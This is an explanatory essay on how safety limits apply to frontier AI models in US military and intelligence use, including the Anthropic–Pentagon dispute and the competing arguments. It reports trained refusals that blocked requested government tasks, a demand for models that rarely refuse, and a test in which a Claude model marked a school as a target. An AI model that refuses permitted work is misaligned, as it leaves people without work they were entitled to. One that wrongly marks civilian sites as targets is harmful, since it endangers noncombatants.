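# Whether AI systems can be kept within safety boundaries in national security and intelligence work

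## What the models do in defence and intelligence work, and what limits them

Armed forces and intelligence agencies have for years used narrow artificial intelligence tools, such as programs that pick out vehicles in aerial footage. More recently they have adopted general-purpose language models, the kind behind public chatbots. The most capable of these at any given time are called frontier models. Four American companies make the models most relevant to this subject: OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini) and xAI (Grok). Their best-documented military customer is the US Department of Defense, commonly known as the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War.

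A general-purpose model will attempt almost any task a user can describe, so a company that sells one to an army is selling help with both travel claims and air strikes. The debate about safety boundaries is over whether anyone can separate such uses, who should decide which to allow, and how those limits would be enforced once the model runs on a classified network, a government network for secret material with no connection to the public internet.

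Most of the public record is American, although Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target* names Russia, China and Israel as adopters of similar systems. Even the American record has large gaps. A reporter for DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* asked all eleven US combatant commands, the headquarters that run military operations, about the main targeting platform. Most said little or referred the questions to the Pentagon, which declined to comment, citing operational security. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, complains that Congress and the public often cannot see how far the use of military AI follows the laws of war. For each role below, it therefore matters a good deal whether an official has confirmed it on the record, whether it comes from anonymous sources, or whether it is so far only a fear.

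### The roles, from paperwork to weapons

The Pentagon counted 378 uses of AI across the department in February 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a Government Accountability Office audit for Congress. The count includes every kind of AI. The uses that involve frontier models are easiest to see in office work, where the stakes are lowest and officials talk most freely.

GenAI.mil is the Pentagon's website for commercial AI models. It opened in December 2025 with Gemini. *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, written by Lopez for the Pentagon's own news service, reports that ChatGPT and Grok were added at the end of August 2026. All three are modified versions of the public models (Breaking Defense, 2026), and the Pentagon has approved them for sensitive but unclassified data. Staff use them for planning documents, policy, logistics and administration. Michael,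 the Pentagon's technology chief, said the number of AI users rose from 80,000 in December to 1.5 million by June (DefenseScoop, 2026). By the end of August it had reached 1.7 million, in a workforce of 3 million (Fortune, 2026).

Those figures count people and don't measure how much work the models do. Cameron Stanley, who heads the Pentagon's AI office, told Congress in May 2026 that staff had deployed over 60,000 AI agents (models that carry out tasks in several steps) through GenAI.mil, some of which give guidance on the law of armed conflict (Stanley, 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*). Four months later, an unnamed official who uses the site told a reporter that it offered no way to build agents, and that 20 minutes with Claude at home accomplished as much as four hours on government systems (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

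Most of the documented examples with higher stakes come from another platform, the Maven Smart System. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to have software sift drone video for its analysts. Google withdrew from the project in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir, a data-analysis company, replaced it. The fullest public description is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from CSIS, a Washington research institute. Maven puts satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents on a single map. At Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, it drew on 179 data sources in 2024. A user can select a target on the map, compare the aircraft or other weapons within reach by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the attack and watch the result. In *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026),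 the AI chief estimates that the system has replaced "six, eight, ten" older ones. Stanley told Congress that it had over 50,000 users. CSIS's figure of roughly 80,000 is a projection based on Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months.

Maven uses two kinds of AI that are often confused. Computer-vision models find objects in imagery and draw a yellow box around each. Language models build on this by answering analysts' questions in ordinary English, looking for patterns across thousands of detections, and helping to draft possible courses of action. Palantir's software connects the two, and until 2026 the language model it used was Claude.

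US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo, has used AI to summarise intelligence. Engineers there built about 33 small tools inside Maven in the first two weeks of the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026. One collected incoming State Department cables and summarised those that might affect the command, such as those on the right to fly over a country. Another gave the commander a summary of the previous 24 hours in about 15 seconds, which had taken four to five hours of staff time. The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* attributes these details to the command's chief data and AI officer, but found only one outlet reporting the number of tools and no independent check on the hours saved. Such analysis can lead quite directly to action. Homeland Security Newswire reports that US forces nearly boarded a Chinese merchant ship after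 an AI system led analysts to believe it was carrying nuclear components to Iran.

The same Transportation Command official described using AI for planning, including tools that anticipate demand for munitions and agents that assessed airfields after Spain had blocked access. Defense One (2026) refers to reports that Pentagon leaders also used Anthropic's tools, including Claude, to plan the early 2026 capture of Nicolás Maduro, then president of Venezuela. The coverage that Defense One and CSIS summarise includes no official confirmation of this, and the reported use could be anything from summarising the weather to choosing the route.

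Named officials confirm that the models are used in cyber operations but give few details. Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads a Pentagon task force on generative AI, said in November 2026 that an agent his team built with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division had cut one cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15 (MeriTalk, *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*). Cyber Command is developing agents for cyber operations with Johns Hopkins University, in which a language model would bring data from many sources into one interface. That project is one of ten from the GAO audit described in *Pentaqon süni intellekti zirehli texnikaya və dəniz dronlarına inteqrasiya etməyi planlaşdırır* (2026), by the Azerbaijani news agency Report. Neither example shows whether the models are used for attack or only for defence.

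Confirmed facts are hardest to separate from anonymous reports on the use of AI to propose targets. Stanley told Congress that Maven and a companion data platform had enabled US forces to strike more than 13,000 targets in Iran. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in a video that AI tools sifted data for his staff, but DefenseScoop notes that he named no system. Michael indirectly confirmed that Claude had run inside Maven when he told reporters in September 2026 that all of the Maven work had moved off Anthropic's models months earlier.

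The Washington Post reported that Maven with Claude suggested hundreds of targets before the first strikes, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. The Post's account, reproduced in Reece (2026), relies on two unnamed people. A report in the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), based on five unnamed sources, said that Claude powers the American version of Maven "in part". It is unclear how much of the ranking came from Claude and how much from Maven's other software. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that people who had watched Stanley's public demonstration of Maven wrongly concluded that AI was running the war.

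The control of weapons carries the highest stakes. A fully autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Officials confirm work that leads in this direction. Stanley described a programme called Swarm Forge as a "semi-autonomous" drone swarm in testing, and Report lists a Special Operations Command system, CHAOS, that would let air and sea drones from different manufacturers operate together autonomously. Neither Stanley nor Report mentions a frontier language model steering the drones or firing weapons. The use of frontier models to pick and attack targets unsupervised, or to conduct mass surveillance of Americans, is a fear that public evidence has not confirmed. The fear of autonomous weapons has some basis in the companies' contracts, however. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) revealed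 that language common to all four companies' contracts lists "autonomous systems" among the areas for which they would refine their models.

### Six ways to enforce a limit

A limit, or safety boundary, is a rule on what a model may do or what people may use it for, plus whatever enforces that rule. Enforcement is easy to forget. The Pentagon adopted ethical principles for AI in February 2020 and built guidance on them. Drawing on the GAO audit, Eisner (2026) reports in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* that, according to officials, the Pentagon's AI weapons and projects do not always follow that guidance closely. Six things can enforce a rule, and they differ in who controls them and when they act.

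| Means | What it is | Who controls it | When it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage policy or contract | Written terms on what the customer may do with the model | Supplier and customer, by agreement | Before use, and after a breach comes to light |
| Trained refusal | The model's learned tendency to decline certain requests | The supplier, through training | When the model reads the request |
| Runtime filter | Separate software that checks requests and answers and can block them | Whoever operates it, supplier or customer | On the way in and on the way out |
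| Hosting | Where the model runs, who may log in, who sees the records and installs updates | The owner of the network, sometimes jointly with the supplier | Before the request, and throughout |
| Human approval | A person who must confirm a result before anyone acts on it | The chain of command | Between the answer and the action |
| Law | Constitutional rights, statutes and the law of armed conflict | Legislatures, courts and military lawyers | Before use through advice, afterwards through investigation |

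Suppose an intelligence analyst has a morning's drone footage of a town in a war zone, and vision software has marked forty vehicles in it. The analyst wants a language model to rank them as possible targets.

Legal and contractual limits apply before the analyst types anything. A military lawyer may have ruled out the whole operation, or put the part of town with the hospital off limits. But the law of armed conflict mainly governs whom one attacks and how, so in a lawful war it will usually allow an analyst to draw up a ranked list. A contract can be stricter than the law if both sides agree. Anthropic's usage policy might have excluded all targeting work. The two restrictions the company finally insisted on, against mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, would not have ruled out this request, because the town is abroad and a person still decides whether to shoot.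 A contract for "all lawful uses", which lets the government use a model for anything the law allows, would not have ruled it out either. Even where a contract does forbid the request, nothing happens on the analyst's screen, because enforcement depends on the supplier learning of the breach and then acting on it.

In *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, Wei and Shu (2026) regard the supplier's power over a model as a danger to the state. A supplier can build its restrictions into the model's behaviour, change that behaviour with an update, or withdraw the service, and the military may be unable to reconstruct why the model withheld an answer. They want the state to own the controls and to treat each model as a replaceable part.

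Hosting determines which models the analyst can reach. If the footage is secret, the analyst cannot use GenAI.mil, because its models are cleared only for unclassified material. Classified networks long offered very few models. Michael said in 2026 that the Pentagon had been "single-threaded" on one AI vendor, and that getting a model onto classified systems takes far more work than putting software on a public cloud. The Pentagon has since signed agreements for those networks with seven companies, according to DW, or eight according to The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"*, which includes Oracle. A network's owner can also block the request by not giving the analyst an account. Hosting also determines what the supplier can see. According to The Intercept, when Bloomberg News asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether his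 company's tools had played a part in an American strike that killed Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know.

If the analyst does have access, a runtime filter may catch the request because it mentions strikes, or the answer because it lists targets with coordinates. Whoever operates the filter decides what it looks for. In Wei and Shu's design the military operates it, so the filter would enforce the commander's rules on an analyst but not a supplier's.

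The model itself may then decline the request. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* reports that the public version of ChatGPT, given a prompt about prioritising drone strikes on enemy fighters, replied that it could not provide such a scheme. The analyst, however, would probably be using a government-tuned model, which the supplier has trained or configured for security customers, usually so that it refuses less. The same article describes a contract document that calls for models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the Pentagon both call the document a draft and deny that the phrase is in the final agreement.

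If nothing has stopped the request, a person sees a ranked list. In Stanley's demonstration of Maven, a user clicks on an object to mark it as a detection, moves the detection into a workflow, compares several ways of striking it, picks one and starts it. A person can stop at any of these clicks. Cooper has promised that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot", and the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* writes that officers "supposedly" review every target before a strike order. Human approval can prevent the strike, but by then the ranking has already shaped which of the forty vehicles the officer looks at first. The law can still be applied after the strike if somebody investigates and the records survive.

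### From the first classified deployment to the breakdown of talks

OpenAI's terms of service prohibited "military and warfare" use until 2024, when the company dropped the ban. Google reversed a similar ban in 2025. Anthropic was nevertheless the first frontier company to reach the classified networks. In November 2024, Palantir announced a partnership to bring Claude to those networks through Palantir's software, which is how Claude entered Maven.

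The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy that Anthropic had written for government. That date and much of what follows about the negotiations come from Anthropic's court petition, which The Vanguard USA summarises, so they are one party's account.

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The Intercept sued for the related documents and obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics and military intelligence to "warfighting" and automated decision-making. Each also agreed to brief the Pentagon on how its models performed and where the technology was heading, comment on the department's AI strategy, take part in simulated crises, and forecast the risks of future models, including its own. In return, the companies could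 receive test data from military uses and briefings on military missions and threats.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that it is a conflict of interest for a company to report on the dangers of its own product. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher on military AI, doubts the limits that companies claim to have put in their contracts, because the companies are so closely involved in military development. The documents released so far don't show whether she is right. The government blacked out an entire section headed "System Oversight" in an amended OpenAI contract of February 2026. The released Google and xAI papers contain no such section, but The Intercept is still waiting for those companies' classified-network agreements, where one would expect to find it.

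According to the petition, the Pentagon insisted in September 2025 that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it gave up every restriction in its government policy except those on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then made its demand general policy in its January 2026 AI strategy, which, according to GAO, called for models free from usage-policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications.

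Accounts of the final talks differ slightly. CSIS describes a renegotiation of the July 2025 contract in which the Pentagon wanted to remove terms it had already accepted. The Intercept describes a follow-up deal for classified networks that Anthropic refused to sign without its two prohibitions. Both accounts can be true, because until then Claude had reached those networks through Palantir. The talks broke down on 27 February 2026, the day OpenAI signed its own agreement for classified use and the day before the first strikes on Iran. A ban on Anthropic's products and a series of lawsuits followed. By November the Pentagon had stopped using Claude altogether, a spokesperson told MeriTalk.

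## The case for leaving every lawful use to the government

The Pentagon gave up Claude rather than accept Anthropic's two restrictions. Its policy is based on a six-page AI strategy memorandum from the Department of War (2026), which Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, signed on 9 January. Hegseth gave his head of acquisition 180 days, until early July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. The order appears in a paragraph that redefines "responsible AI", alongside a ban on models with ideological "tuning". Hegseth cites no case of a usage policy blocking a lawful operation.

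Most of his reasoning is about speed. He calls military AI a race, tells officials to weigh risks as if the country were at war, and writes that moving too slowly is a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", meaning models that don't quite do what people intend. A board that meets monthly may waive any requirement that slows adoption, unless a statute imposes it. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said "Speed defines victory in the AI era", according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. He also thinks the department has long used too little AI, according to *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026).

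The government's lawyers and the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank close to President Trump, defend the Pentagon's refusal to accept two narrow exceptions on grounds that go beyond speed. They start from the question of who may decide how a country fights.

### Elected officials answer for the use of force

In a democracy, the people who decide to use force answer to voters, Congress and the courts, while a company's managers answer to its owners. If a usage policy forbids something the law allows, the managers, whom voters cannot remove, have in effect overruled elected officials on a question of war. O'Neill (2026), in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*, objects to leaving control of operations to a "private permission structure". The argument applies even if Anthropic's limits are wise, because a sensible rule from one company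 sets a precedent for a foolish one from another.

Anthropic's supporters can answer that the company overruled nobody, because it only declined to sell a service for two purposes and the government could buy that service elsewhere. AFPI accepts part of this argument. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) grants that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but he objects to a supplier becoming part of military systems and then keeping a veto over lawful operations.

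He has a point about dependence. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the Pentagon required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months after declaring the company a security risk. In September, six months later, Michael told Vincent that about 90% of the classified work had moved. A refusal after soldiers have built their work around a product harms the government much more than a refusal at the outset, when it loses only one bidder. But by Anthropic's account, the Pentagon asked to change the terms, and the company did not surprise a dependent customer with new restrictions.

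Secrecy is a more serious problem for the argument. Officials can be held accountable for a use of force only if someone outside the chain of command learns of it. When the work is on a classified network, the public and the people affected usually don't. Congress may not learn everything the law entitles it to know, either. S&P Global reported that at a March 2026 court hearing, the government's lawyer, Eric Hamilton, conceded that Hegseth's letters to congressional committees about Anthropic left out a legally required discussion of milder measures. Hegseth's department would decide which uses count as lawful, yet Hamilton also conceded that Hegseth's public post forbidding military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic had no legal effect.

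Defenders can reply that these admissions came out in open court, which is how accountability should work. Thayer agrees that the words "national security" must not end judicial review, a position close to that of the 149 former judges who supported Anthropic in a brief that Gibson Dunn (2026) filed. Defenders can add that a supplier is poorly placed to oversee how its tools are used, given that Anthropic's chief executive didn't know whether the company's tools had played a part in the strike that killed Iranian schoolchildren.

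That is a good reason not to rely on the supplier, but it doesn't show that anyone else is checking how the government uses the model. Anthropic could sue because it knew what the government had done to it, but someone whose records a model searches in secret doesn't know there is anything to sue over.

### Rules written before the emergency

The Pentagon also said, in S&P Global's account, that it could not let a private company dictate how it uses its tools in a national security emergency. Suppose that several hundred drones attack a warship at once, too many for the crew to approve each shot. The ship's defences rely on a model whose contract forbids fully autonomous weapons, and the people who drafted it did not foresee such an attack. The captain can break the contract, call the supplier or fight with weaker defences. The example is hypothetical, and no public evidence shows a frontier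 model in that role, but a contract signed today may still be in force when one is used that way.

An exception for emergencies could address this problem, but somebody would have to declare the emergency. If the company made that decision, it would keep its veto, and if the government made it, the restriction would last only until an official wanted to lift it. A contract could require the government to justify each exception afterwards to an inspector or a court, which would preserve part of the limit.

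Statutes also bind armies in emergencies that legislators did not foresee, and armies accept this. Defenders of leaving every lawful use to the government reply that Congress can amend a statute, and voters can punish it for failing to, whereas only the company can amend its usage policy. The argument from emergencies therefore depends heavily on the argument from democratic authority, and mainly adds a sense of how much harm a bad rule might do.

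This argument is also much stronger against one of Anthropic's two restrictions than the other. Air defence may leave only seconds to act, but a system for searching the data of millions of Americans takes time to build, and officials who want one can go to Congress first. After a terrorist attack they might say they couldn't wait, but that is when the restriction's supporters would most want it to hold. Hegseth's memorandum gives no examples, and defenders can fairly reply that nobody can give an example of an unforeseen event. But that reply would work against any limit, including those the Pentagon sets for itself.

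### A tool that may decline

A commander who plans around a piece of software needs to know that it will work when it is needed, and a supplier's ordinary commercial decisions can put that in doubt. Thayer argues that a supplier's power to withhold its product, change it or attach conditions to it is a risk to operations even if the supplier does not intend sabotage. Wei and Shu add, in a conceptual paper that reports no experiments, that the possibility of withdrawal alone gives the supplier bargaining power.

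In court the government went further, with Hamilton arguing that trust had broken down so badly that Anthropic might manipulate future updates to interfere with military operations. Judge Rita Lin questioned why a supplier's questions should make anyone suspect a "kill switch". Anthropic's lawyer said that the company could not alter Claude once it was running on government systems, and Hamilton did not dispute it. The government conceded that it had no evidence that Anthropic could update the model there without the government's consent, though it said an audit was under way. That leaves the more modest worry that a model may refuse some requests because of its training and that a supplier might not deliver future versions.

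Michael's remedy for dependence is to have several suppliers. He told Vincent that relying on one model had been a mistake "independent of whether we had a dispute with Anthropic", because the leading model changes every month and the military could have been stuck with one that had fallen behind. He said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found Grok much faster than both, though this is the impression of an official with a stake in the switch. Hegseth's memorandum supports the same approach by requiring systems whose parts other companies can replace.

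The more easily the Pentagon can change models, though, the less it needs every supplier to accept the same terms. Wei and Shu propose that military buyers test whether the mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy or withdrew. A force that passed this test could keep a supplier with restrictions and send the tasks it forbids to another model.

The defenders' best answer is that backup suppliers help only if they don't share the restriction. If all the leading companies adopted the same ban, a commander would have several models that all refused the same request. A standard term in every contract prevents that, but it also excludes any company that won't sign, including one that may have the best model for ordinary work.

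The wish for predictability is also hard to reconcile with another order in the Department of War memorandum, which calls for the newest models to reach the forces within 30 days of public release. Each new version may handle requests differently from the last. The Pentagon can choose when to install it and can test it beforehand, but Hegseth names testing and certification among the areas where he wants "blockers" removed. He seems willing to accept a good deal of unpredictability from hasty deployment, but not from a supplier's policy.

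### The comparison with a missile maker

A company may refuse to make missiles, but once it has sold them, the buyer chooses the targets. On this argument, an AI model is another piece of military equipment, and its maker has no better claim to decide how it is used.

Two differences weaken the comparison. A missile is finished when it leaves the factory, while the makers of language models keep releasing new versions and deciding how each will behave. In that respect a model resembles a service, and buyers and sellers of services routinely agree on what the service covers. A missile's design also limits what anyone can do with it, and nobody can use one to read a million people's messages. A general-purpose model has no such built-in limits, so written terms have to set some of them.

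Defenders can argue that the first difference supports their case, because if a maker can change a weapon after selling it, the buyer has more reason to demand a promise of no interference. The buyer can also install a fixed version on its own network, which makes the model about as finished a product as a missile. Admissions at the March hearing suggest that Claude on Pentagon systems was already close to this. Defenders can also point out that armies buy general-purpose products such as trucks and radios, whose makers don't expect to approve each journey or call.

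The comparison therefore holds fairly well for any one installed version, but less well for the relationship the Pentagon wants, in which a supplier delivers its latest model within weeks of release and keeps adapting it for military users. Thayer concedes that a company may decline the government's business, and because each delivery is a new decision to supply, that concession would seem to apply to the next version as well as the first.

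### Support from outside the government

AFPI has been the government's main outside ally in the litigation. Thayer says it filed the only outside brief supporting the Pentagon in the federal appeals court in Washington. After that court ruled for the Pentagon, Anthropic asked the full bench to rehear the case. In November, Foretek (2026) reported that a Trump-aligned think tank, very probably AFPI again, had urged the judges to refuse. Its brief cited Anthropic's own statements about the threats frontier models pose to the world. The implied reasoning seems to be that technology this dangerous belongs under public control, though the same statements could equally support more limits on its use.

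The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists a much longer and more varied set of briefs for Anthropic than for the government, including briefs from retired senior officers, former national security officials, technology trade groups, the libertarian Cato Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union. This imbalance is weaker evidence against "all lawful uses" than it appears, because the case concerns the Pentagon's decision to shut Anthropic out of defence work. A person can oppose that decision and still believe that the Pentagon should insist on the term and buy from another supplier. The argument from democratic authority supports walking away from a deal, but it would take a further argument to justify punishing the other party.

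### Whether civilian agencies demand the same term

For a few months in 2026, it looked as if the Pentagon's term would spread to the rest of the government. In March, the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs purchasing contracts for many federal agencies, published a draft clause called *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). It would have given the government an irrevocable licence, for the length of the contract, to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose". It would also have required the system to answer requests regardless of the supplier's "discretionary policies", but would not have required the supplier to retrain its model. The draft was less absolute than Hegseth's instruction because it let an agency and a supplier revise the licence for a particular order.

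GSA retreated after companies objected. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, report that the June version dropped both the "any lawful" licence and the rule against refusals. It limited the government to the purposes set out in each contract. GSA issued the final clause on 28 September. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) lists the final clause's three main changes as a narrower scope, more protection for suppliers' intellectual property and a softer duty of accuracy. It doesn't list a return of the "any lawful" licence, so the term appears to remain a Pentagon policy rather than a rule for the whole government.

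This is a problem for the argument from democratic authority, which applies to a tax office as much as to an army. If elected officials must control every lawful use of what they buy, GSA should not have given way. Defenders can reply that an army at war, unlike a civilian agency, cannot wait while lawyers negotiate, but then their case depends mostly on the arguments about emergencies and reliability.

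The civilian clause still gives the government considerable power over suppliers. It overrides any supplier policy that conflicts with it, and FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* quotes a provision that lets the government suspend use of a model at any time. The clause took effect on 19 October. According to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, GSA plans a formal rulemaking with another round of public comment, which could change the terms again.

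## The case for a few limits held by the developer

Anthropic accepts much of the Pentagon's argument. The day before the talks collapsed, its chief executive wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that military decisions belong to the Department of War, not private companies, and that the department may hire whichever contractors it chooses. He still refused to supply Claude for two purposes. He holds that a company can sell an army a model for nearly every use and refuse the few it considers unsafe or wrong.

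### What the two restrictions cover

The first restriction is on mass domestic surveillance. Amodei worries that AI can combine scattered records, each harmless alone, into a detailed picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a huge scale. He doesn't say how many people must be watched for surveillance to count as "mass". The restriction protects only Americans. Amodei supports lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence, so an agency could use Claude to search foreigners' messages on any scale the law allows.

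The second restriction is on fully autonomous weapons, which he defines as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely and automate selecting and engaging targets". It does not cover partially autonomous weapons, like those used in Ukraine, which he calls vital to the defence of democracy.

Anthropic offered Claude for every other lawful use, and repeated this a day later in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*. Amodei lists intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among the jobs Claude was already doing. The analyst's ranked list of vehicles would also have been allowed.

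Ordinary customers get much stricter terms. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, they may not design weapons, write software for targeting or fire control, or track people's movements and communications without consent. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*. One clause lets Anthropic loosen the rules for certain government customers if it judges the remaining restrictions and safeguards adequate.

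Anthropic began making such exceptions in 2024. Its *Expanding access to Claude for government* describes contracts that let selected agencies use Claude for lawful foreign intelligence analysis, for instance to combat human trafficking or identify sabotage campaigns. A year later the company announced versions of Claude for agencies that work on classified networks. According to Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025), these went through the same safety testing as its other models. Nextgov's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025) reports that the company tuned them for classified material, intelligence and defence documents, foreign languages and dialects, and cybersecurity data.

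Anthropic's help page *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (16 March 2026) explains how the company decides which agencies qualify for an exception. Anthropic considers whether the model suits the task, what the agency may legally do, what safeguards exist against misuse and mistakes, whether the agency will keep talking to Anthropic, and how much independent and democratic oversight the agency is under.

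The help page is stricter than the offer Amodei had described a few weeks earlier. Its only example of an exception is foreign intelligence analysis, and it keeps the bans on designing or using weapons, on domestic surveillance and on malicious cyber operations. The exceptions apply only to models at "AI Safety Level 2" on the company's own scale, under which more dangerous models require stronger safeguards. The Pentagon had presumably negotiated separate terms, since Anthropic says it dropped all but the two restrictions during the talks.

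This gap between public and negotiated terms may explain a complaint that Emil Michael made on CNBC in November. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic's terms of service also forbid "battlefield management" and weapons development, which would make far more than two restrictions. Both bans appear in the public usage policy. If he meant that document, he was describing the terms for ordinary customers rather than the offer the Pentagon had turned down. He still has a point about defence contractors, because the clause that lets Anthropic loosen its rules mentions only government customers. A missile manufacturer that buys Claude on standard terms can't use it to design missiles.

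### Reliability and rights

Anthropic gives a different reason for each restriction, and better models would weaken only one of them.

Anthropic opposes fully autonomous weapons because it thinks today's frontier models are too unreliable and would endanger American troops and civilians. Amodei grants that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense". He says he offered to work with the Pentagon to make them more reliable and that the Pentagon did not accept. A company that objected on principle would probably not make that offer. If a model could tell soldiers from civilians as well as trained troops can, most of Anthropic's objection would no longer apply.

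Some of it would remain, because Amodei also wants oversight and guardrails that he says do not yet exist. But he does not name a test, an acceptable error rate, or anyone outside the company who would judge whether a model has met the standard, so Anthropic would decide when its own restriction ends. The Pentagon could suspect it of waiting too long, and critics of autonomous weapons could suspect it of lifting the restriction too early to win a contract.

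Some of Anthropic's supporters want a permanent ban. Catholic Moral Theologians and Ethicists (2026), a group of fourteen scholars, filed a court brief supporting the company in March. In Catholic teaching on just war, a person must judge whether an attack is proportionate to its military goal and whether it spares noncombatants. The scholars believe pattern matching cannot replace this practical judgment, however accurate it becomes. They acknowledge that their position is stricter than Anthropic's, but agree that the technology isn't ready now.

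The case against mass surveillance applies even if the model makes no mistakes. Anthropic calls such surveillance a violation of fundamental rights. Amodei adds that where it is legal, that is only because the law has not caught up with AI, and gives the example of personal data the government can buy without a warrant. A more accurate model makes the problem worse because it can compile fuller files on more people.

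Changes in the law would matter more. If Congress banned the practice, Anthropic's restriction would only duplicate the statute. If Congress expressly authorised it, Anthropic could no longer say that the law had lagged behind. It would be asserting its own view of Americans' rights against that of their elected legislature, and the argument from democratic authority would be strongest in that case.

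The theologians also object to mass surveillance because it moves the power to watch and judge people from their communities to a distant central authority. This violates the Catholic principle of subsidiarity, which holds that the most local competent body should handle a decision. They also argue from human dignity, which gives no obvious reason to protect only Americans, but their brief, like Anthropic's restriction, deals only with domestic surveillance.

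### What a developer knows about its model

A developer trains its model, tests it and hears about failures from many customers, so it should know the weaknesses better than any single buyer. It also bears some responsibility for what it sells. A manufacturer that knew an aircraft part cracked in extreme cold would be at fault for selling it for Arctic flights, even if the customer insisted. Amodei makes a similar argument when he writes that Anthropic will not knowingly supply a product that puts troops and civilians at risk.

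Engineers at rival companies share his view of the technology. *Breaking Down Amicus Briefs in Anthropic's Fight with the Pentagon* (Lima-Strong and Hendrix, 2026) describes a brief in which nearly 50 Google and OpenAI employees, writing in a personal capacity, told the court that the best current systems "cannot safely or reliably handle fully autonomous lethal targeting". Their opinion carries more weight than Anthropic's own because they work for its competitors, although people who volunteer to sign a brief may not be typical of their colleagues.

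A test from November 2026 supports Anthropic's case for limits, though the results embarrass the company. NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing* reports that Vals AI, an American evaluation firm, asked models to mark military targets in computer-generated drone images and real satellite photographs. One set of photographs showed a school beside a military compound in southern Iran, which American missiles had reportedly hit on the first day of the war. Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school as a target in 69% of its responses, twice the rate of any other company's model. OpenAI's three models never marked it.

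The result supports Anthropic's claim that its models are not ready to choose targets alone, but it counts against the claim that a developer knows its model best. Anthropic's public rules forbid targeting work, yet Opus 5.5 marked at least one target in 92% of satellite responses, up from 6% for Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. Anthropic called the results "not acceptable" and said it was building more safeguards. Its own tests may have already revealed the trend, but if so, the company hadn't fixed the problem before an outside firm published the result.

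A developer's superior knowledge of its model doesn't by itself justify a restriction, because the developer could give the Pentagon its test results and let officials weigh the risk. To justify imposing a restriction, Anthropic also has to rely on its responsibility as the seller. Knowledge of a model's failures also does little to justify the restriction on surveillance, where the main fear is that the model will work well. Anthropic's engineers can explain what Claude could do with scattered personal data, but they have no special authority on how much privacy Americans should have.

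### Whether the restrictions amount to a veto

*In Claude We Trust?* (Thayer, 2026) argues from democratic authority that no company should be able to "dictate the terms of war". In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) replies that the restrictions concern "high-level usage areas" and leave operational decisions to the military. On this account, commanders know in advance what they can't use Claude for, and Anthropic does not review individual missions.

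The retired judges who backed Anthropic reminded the court that "no one is trying to force the Department to contract with Anthropic" (Gold, 2026, *Former judges side with Anthropic and raise concerns*). To ease the problem of dependence, Amodei promised that during a switch to another supplier, Anthropic would keep providing its models at nominal cost, with help from its engineers.

His reply works only if the limits don't interfere with operations, and there is some evidence that they did. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the appeals court found that restrictions trained into Claude had stopped it from doing tasks government users requested. The court also cited a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude from an overseas military operation. Anthropic had said in February that, to the best of its knowledge, the two restrictions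 had not affected any government mission. Both accounts can be true if the refused tasks fell under some other restriction, or if they were too minor to affect a mission.

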